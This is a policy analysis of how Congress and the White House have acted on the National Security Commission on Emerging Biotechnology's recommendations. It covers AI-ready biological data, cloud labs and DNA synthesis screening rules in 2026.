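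Young's best argument for government help concerned antibiotics. Drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 Americans a year, he said at the August hearing, yet many companies that developed new antibiotics had gone bankrupt. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to keep them effective, which limits sales. The antibiotic market fails regardless of what China does, so the argument justifies help for antibiotics but not necessarily for the whole industry.

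Neither Young nor Rozo mentioned the $15 billion in their prepared remarks that day. Young spoke of research incentives, cooperation with allies and less red tape. Rozo praised a bill by Young and Senator Maggie Hassan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, that would let companies immediately deduct their full research costs. The Finance Committee handles taxes, trade and federal health insurance, so these topics suited the audience. But a deduction helps most when a company already has taxable profits, and many young biotechnology companies have none for years, so it is a poor substitute for the direct investment that the commissioners proposed in 2025.

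### What Congress has done with the recommendations

The commission regularly publishes a count of its results:

| Date in 2026 | Recommendations with legislative action | Separate bills | Provisions signed into law |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | 34 | 14 | 25 |
| May 1 | 35 | 21 | 26 |
| June 1 | 36 | 29 | 26 |
| August 1 | 40 | 32 | 26 |

By January 1, Congress had enacted 21 provisions and the White House had acted on nine recommendations. The number of bills more than doubled between April and August, but only one more provision became law. By August, Congress had enacted at least part of 25 recommendations, about half the plan. It had taken some action on another 15 and no action on nine.

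The NSCEB also counts partial adoption, so a law that orders a study can count as much as one that pays for a factory. Rozo gave senators the figures of 40 and 26 without that qualification. The count is a fair measure of the attention Congress has given the commission, but it does not show how much of the $15 billion Congress has provided or whether any program has worked.

Coordination is one example of the gap. The 2026 defense act set up a Biotechnology Management Office in the Pentagon, which can coordinate the military's work but not that of civilian agencies. In their 2027 spending plans, House appropriators recognized the importance of central coordination and asked the White House budget office to report on biotechnology spending across the government. The report would be useful to a White House coordinator but would not establish that position. In August, senators released farm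 bill text that would establish a biotechnology policy office in the Department of Agriculture, according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026). Alex Padilla had proposed such an office.

On September 24, 2026, in its last months, the commission announced two more bills, which would designate parts of the industry as critical infrastructure, the label for systems whose failure would endanger the country. Young, Bice and Ro Khanna backed them. One would cover biotechnology and biomanufacturing facilities and strengthen their protection under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the other would cover biological data. The commission also lists both as House amendments by Khanna. This protection guards against sabotage and theft, but it would not help a company that cannot raise the money to build a plant.

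The annual defense act for 2027 is the commission's best remaining chance to add to its total before it closes. Both armed services committees approved versions with biotechnology provisions in June. These would offer prizes for research and commercial development, let the Pentagon's Industrial Base Fund support biomanufacturing, and order a review of whether military product standards disadvantage biological materials. Congress was still weighing additions to the bill on December 3, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

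## What the commissioners say about artificial intelligence in biology

The commissioners want Congress to treat biological data as a national resource, largely because artificial intelligence (AI) is trained on it. They call the combined use of AI and biotechnology "AIxBio". Their proposals would give researchers better data and more laboratory capacity, and would make dangerous DNA harder to buy. The proposals would put few limits on AI models, but some biosecurity researchers now want binding rules for those models.

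### How AI models learn from biology

The NSCEB staff paper *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024) distinguishes chatbots, which learn from written text, from biological design tools, which learn from data such as genetic sequences, microscope images and the shapes of molecules.

A protein is a long chain of building blocks that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers train a design tool on proteins whose shape and sequence of building blocks they already know. The model predicts a shape from each sequence, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the model to reduce it. After many rounds, the model can predict shapes that nobody has measured. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. *America's AI Action Plan Implications for Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), from the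 Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls the archive a critical resource.

Scientists can also work in the other direction, by specifying a shape or function and having a model propose sequences that might produce it. They make and test the best candidates, then train the model on the results. A chatbot can help plan the experiments or work out why one failed, and robots can carry out much of the work.

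A shortage of data limits what artificial intelligence can do in biology. In 2024, commission staff estimated that about 100,000 proteins had measured structures, while billions of protein sequences were known. Other data exist but are hard to combine. The commissioners wrote in *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a chapter of their April 2025 report, that even laboratories within one organization arrange their data differently, so a researcher might need months to answer a single question. Automated laboratories could produce consistent data in bulk, but they are expensive to build and use.

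### From the 2024 papers to the 2025 recommendations

Commission staff wrote the first AIxBio papers in January 2024, with input from the expert commissioners. The papers did not commit the commission to a position. In NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), staff judged that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon. They argued that chatbots offered little that was not already on the internet and could not replace hands-on laboratory training. Staff were more worried about design tools, but only when experts used them.

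The judgment about chatbots is now out of date. In June 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter stating that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures. The Foundation for American Innovation helped organize the letter and published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

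NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024), a staff list of possible responses, suggested a central office for biological data and a network of "cloud labs" (automated laboratories that scientists operate remotely) to speed research. To limit harm, it suggested guidance on publishing the code of potentially dangerous models, yearly intelligence assessments, and an independent group to assess the risks of AI models.

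In April 2025, the commissioners turned their ideas on data and cloud labs into formal recommendations, with more detailed plans for supplying AI with data. Their plans for testing AI became vaguer. In the report's chapter on safety, they proposed a new body instead of the independent group. Its duties would be much wider and would include "lab testing of equipment and advanced tools". That could cover AI models, but the commissioners did not name them.

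### The case for moving faster

AlphaFold is the best argument for investing in data. Its developers could build on an archive that biologists had already filled and standardized. If researchers had equally good data on cells, microbes and crops, they might make similar advances there.

In January 2024, the commission's staff named three main risks of AIxBio, the first being that the United States would fail to use it. Models that help an attacker can also help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, so slower research could weaken the country's defenses. The commissioners add that China uses public data from around the world while closing off its own.

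Three bills would put this case into law:

| Bill | What it would do | Sponsors, with commissioners first | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907, S. 4069) | Direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help develop standards that make biological data usable by AI, and set minimum requirements for some federally funded research | Young, Khanna; Luján, Obernolte | March 2026 |
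| Cloud LAB Act (H.R. 7801, S. 2676) | Direct the National Science Foundation to set up a national network of cloud labs | Young, Khanna; Kim, Obernolte | August 2025 in the Senate, March 2026 in the House |
| Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307, S. 4770) | Direct the Department of Energy to create a single point of entry to biological data, especially federal data | Young, Padilla; Rounds, Kim, Van Epps, Auchincloss | June 2026 |

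The standards bill would require the most work from individual scientists. Under the commissioners' plan, federally funded researchers with large datasets would have to make them available to other people's software within a year of collection, including the raw measurements, experimental controls and machine-readable descriptions. This takes time that many laboratories would rather spend on research. The commissioners therefore proposed a two-year trial to check the burden, followed by three years to put the rules fully into effect.

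The commissioners wanted a national laboratory to run the Web of Biological Data and connect existing federal collections first. The Senate bill would require an implementation plan within a year. The Cloud LAB Act would create a 12-year pilot program with competitive grants, an advisory board and safeguards for data access and cybersecurity, according to Congress.wiki's *Cloud LAB Act of 2025*. The Senate sent that bill to the Commerce Committee. The other two bills were still pending in August 2026, when the NSCEB reported that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its sister company in drug discovery, had endorsed them. Both companies would benefit from better public data.

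The executive branch has acted before Congress. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 reflected four of the commission's recommendations, according to ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership*. The commission called the plan "a critical step" the day it came out. By August 2026 the National Science Foundation had also announced $400 million for a network of cloud labs that AI can program. Such a network no longer needs the Cloud LAB Act to get started, but the act could make the program last longer and write its safeguards into law.

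### The case for safeguards

People who want safeguards first, or at least alongside, worry that the same tools could help someone cause a catastrophe. Making a biological weapon has required rare knowledge and laboratory skill. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are making capabilities once limited to state programs increasingly available to others. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) similarly warns that AI shortens work that once took years of specialized training.

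On this view, waiting for proof would be dangerous because the harm could not be undone. An engineered disease could spread far beyond its origin, and developers cannot recall a model or a dataset once other people have copied it.

The evidence so far is thin. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) describes a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of AI-enabled biological tools. Even the signatories of the June 2026 letter called the evidence about present threats mixed, though they did not doubt that AI was improving quickly.

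After his remark about tail risks, Young said that government's job was to think about "creative ways to deal with the risk of catastrophic events happening". He was speaking about the life sciences in general and did not propose a rule for AI. But anyone who applies that reasoning to competition with China should also apply it to misuse.

Cloud labs are the hardest case for both sides. In 2024, commission staff were reassured that a chatbot could not give an amateur laboratory skills, but a cloud lab does the physical work for its users. Its operator can also check every request, which nobody can do in a private laboratory. Whether the network increases or reduces the risk will depend on how well operators check users and their experiments.

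### How gene synthesis screening works

A dangerous design on a computer can do no harm until somebody makes it. Most researchers order custom DNA from specialist companies, so the order is a good place to stop misuse. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) describes the usual process. A researcher designs a sequence and sends it to a company, which checks the sequence for potential dangers and then checks the customer, either itself or through an outside firm. The company then fills or refuses the order, and may alert the authorities.

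AI could worsen a weakness in sequence screening. Companies look for matches with material known to be dangerous, so they may miss a dangerous new design that doesn't resemble anything on a list. In NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, another chapter of the April 2025 report, the commissioners wrote that policies based on lists tend to fall behind the technology. The government had taken 13 years to update its screening guidance, which was still voluntary in February 2025. The commissioners also disliked moratoria, which they said cause researchers to lose time, money and public trust.

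The commissioners' alternative, Recommendation 4.4A, is a new body, probably in the Department of Commerce, that would enforce screening and bring scattered safety rules together. It would also fund research on using machine learning to judge unfamiliar sequences, and let companies report problems without fear of blame. NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) includes a similar idea for reporting and points to how the aviation industry shares safety information.

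The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, endorsed the proposed body but wants 1–2% of federal biotechnology investment to go to biosafety and biosecurity, or $150 million to $300 million of the commission's $15 billion. It also wants agencies to review biosecurity risks before they award research grants.

### Screening rules in 2026

Congress and the White House have taken different approaches to screening:

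| Measure | Who would have to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | Nobody; the standards are voluntary | Senate Commerce Committee received it on July 21, 2026 |
| White House screening policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued November 5, 2026; full force in October 2027 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to people in the United States | Pending in the Senate |

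The House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes the bill, which relies on voluntary standards, as biosecurity "without regulation". According to BillTrack50, NIST's work on the standards with industry, universities and nonprofits would cost $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031. Voluntary standards are quick to revise and cheap for small companies, but a customer refused by one company can look for another that does not check.

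NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the White House policy. Certified suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the individual units of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but they are not required to. A future president could also change the policy.

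The Senate bill would close most of that gap. Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules on screening sequences and customers. Auditors would test companies at random, and violators could owe up to $750,000. The bill relies on a list of dangerous sequences, the method the commissioners criticized, but it includes a fast way to add new ones and requires research on predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does.

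The bill would carry out only part of recommendation 4.4A, as the NSCEB acknowledged in its June newsletter. It would have the White House science office study whether the country needs the new body, but would not create it.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules could spread abroad, because foreign suppliers would want to keep selling in the US. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it.

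The open letter came out on June 3, 2026. The commission counted 69 signatories, including the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives of DNA companies, and several people skeptical of dramatic predictions about AI. The signatories asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory before its session ended. S. 3741 as introduced does not expressly require suppliers to keep records of their orders, so the White House policy is closer to the letter on that point.

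None of the eleven commissioners signed the letter, and neither did Jason Kelly, the former chair. For the four legislators, this is weak evidence of their views, since the letter was addressed to people like them. The commission publicized the letter and promotes the Cotton-Klobuchar bill as a partial version of its own proposal. Neither Young nor Padilla was a sponsor when Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the bill. Another bill on screening, H.R. 10197, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31. NTI wants Congress to merge it with S. 3741 and pass the result early in 2027, after the commission has closed.

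### Where individual commissioners stand

Young has been the most active commissioner on AI legislation. In May 2024 he, Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds published a Senate roadmap for AI policy, which the NSCEB applauded. In August 2025 he was preparing four AI and biotechnology bills, according to Axios' *Sen. Todd Young readies AI biotech bill package* (2025). When he introduced the Web of Biological Data Act in June 2026, he said it would preserve privacy protections and keep American data from the Chinese Communist Party, as Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* reported. Those safeguards concern who holds the data and don't address misuse by a researcher who has lawful access.

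Padilla worked with Young on that bill, and Khanna sponsors the House versions of the other two. Padilla, Khanna, Bice and Young all back America's Living Library Act, which would have the Interior Department collect genetic data from plants, animals and microbes on public land. The commission says the data would help train future AI models. Sponsorship shows that the four support building up data, but not how worried each is about misuse.

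Schmidt's personal position on AI controls goes further than the commission's. In March 2025, a month before the commission's report, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They argued that governments should keep AI capabilities that could help make weapons, including biological ones, away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

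Titus supplied a written statement that Schumer's office posted online. Commission staff cited it in January 2024 when they suggested systematic ways to assess whether AI could lead to the creation of harmful organisms. In a 2026 post that the NSCEB reprinted, he stressed competition instead, writing that the future would belong to countries that "build with" biology. Rozo said in April 2025 that what matters about a technology is who uses it. This remark was not specifically about AI, but it fits better with checks on customers than with limits on the tools.

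### Are checks on DNA orders enough?

Few people in this debate oppose screening, and the commission supports making it enforceable. There is more disagreement about whether the government should also control the AI models and data that people use before they place an order.

The commission's approach to data is the closer of the two to what outside researchers want. It proposed matching access controls on the Web of Biological Data to the sensitivity of the data, so that medical records, for example, would get more protection than plant genomes. In an April 2026 memo, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026), a nonprofit research partnership, built on this idea by asking for federal "managed-access infrastructure" that would open most data to researchers while protecting the riskiest from misuse. Preventing misuse differs from protecting privacy, because measurements on a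 virus may look harmless and identify no patient but still be dangerous. Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*, reported on the September 2026 bills on biotechnology and genomic data. Those bills address cyberattacks, so they would not settle who should have access to the data.

The gap is wider on AI models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat general-purpose AI, biological AI tools, biological data and DNA synthesis as four separate areas for prevention. Another paper from the Belfer Center proposes that licensed private auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards in the most advanced models. The government would define the safety outcomes, and the auditors would check whether developers met them. The commission has made no comparable proposal in recommendation 4.4A or in the three data and laboratory bills, and S. 3741 does not regulate AI models.

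The best defense of the commission's approach is that screening catches a dangerous order whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook. It also works when the customer used a foreign model or one that anyone can download, which an American auditor might not be able to reach. Rules on models could also slow useful research, as the Belfer paper acknowledges.

But this defense depends on screeners recognizing dangerous designs that nobody has seen before. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screeners against sequences designed by AI. Good results would strengthen the case for leaving biological design tools unrestricted, but if screeners often failed, Congress would have good reason to also control access to the most dangerous tools and data, because screeners might not recognize a dangerous order when it arrived.
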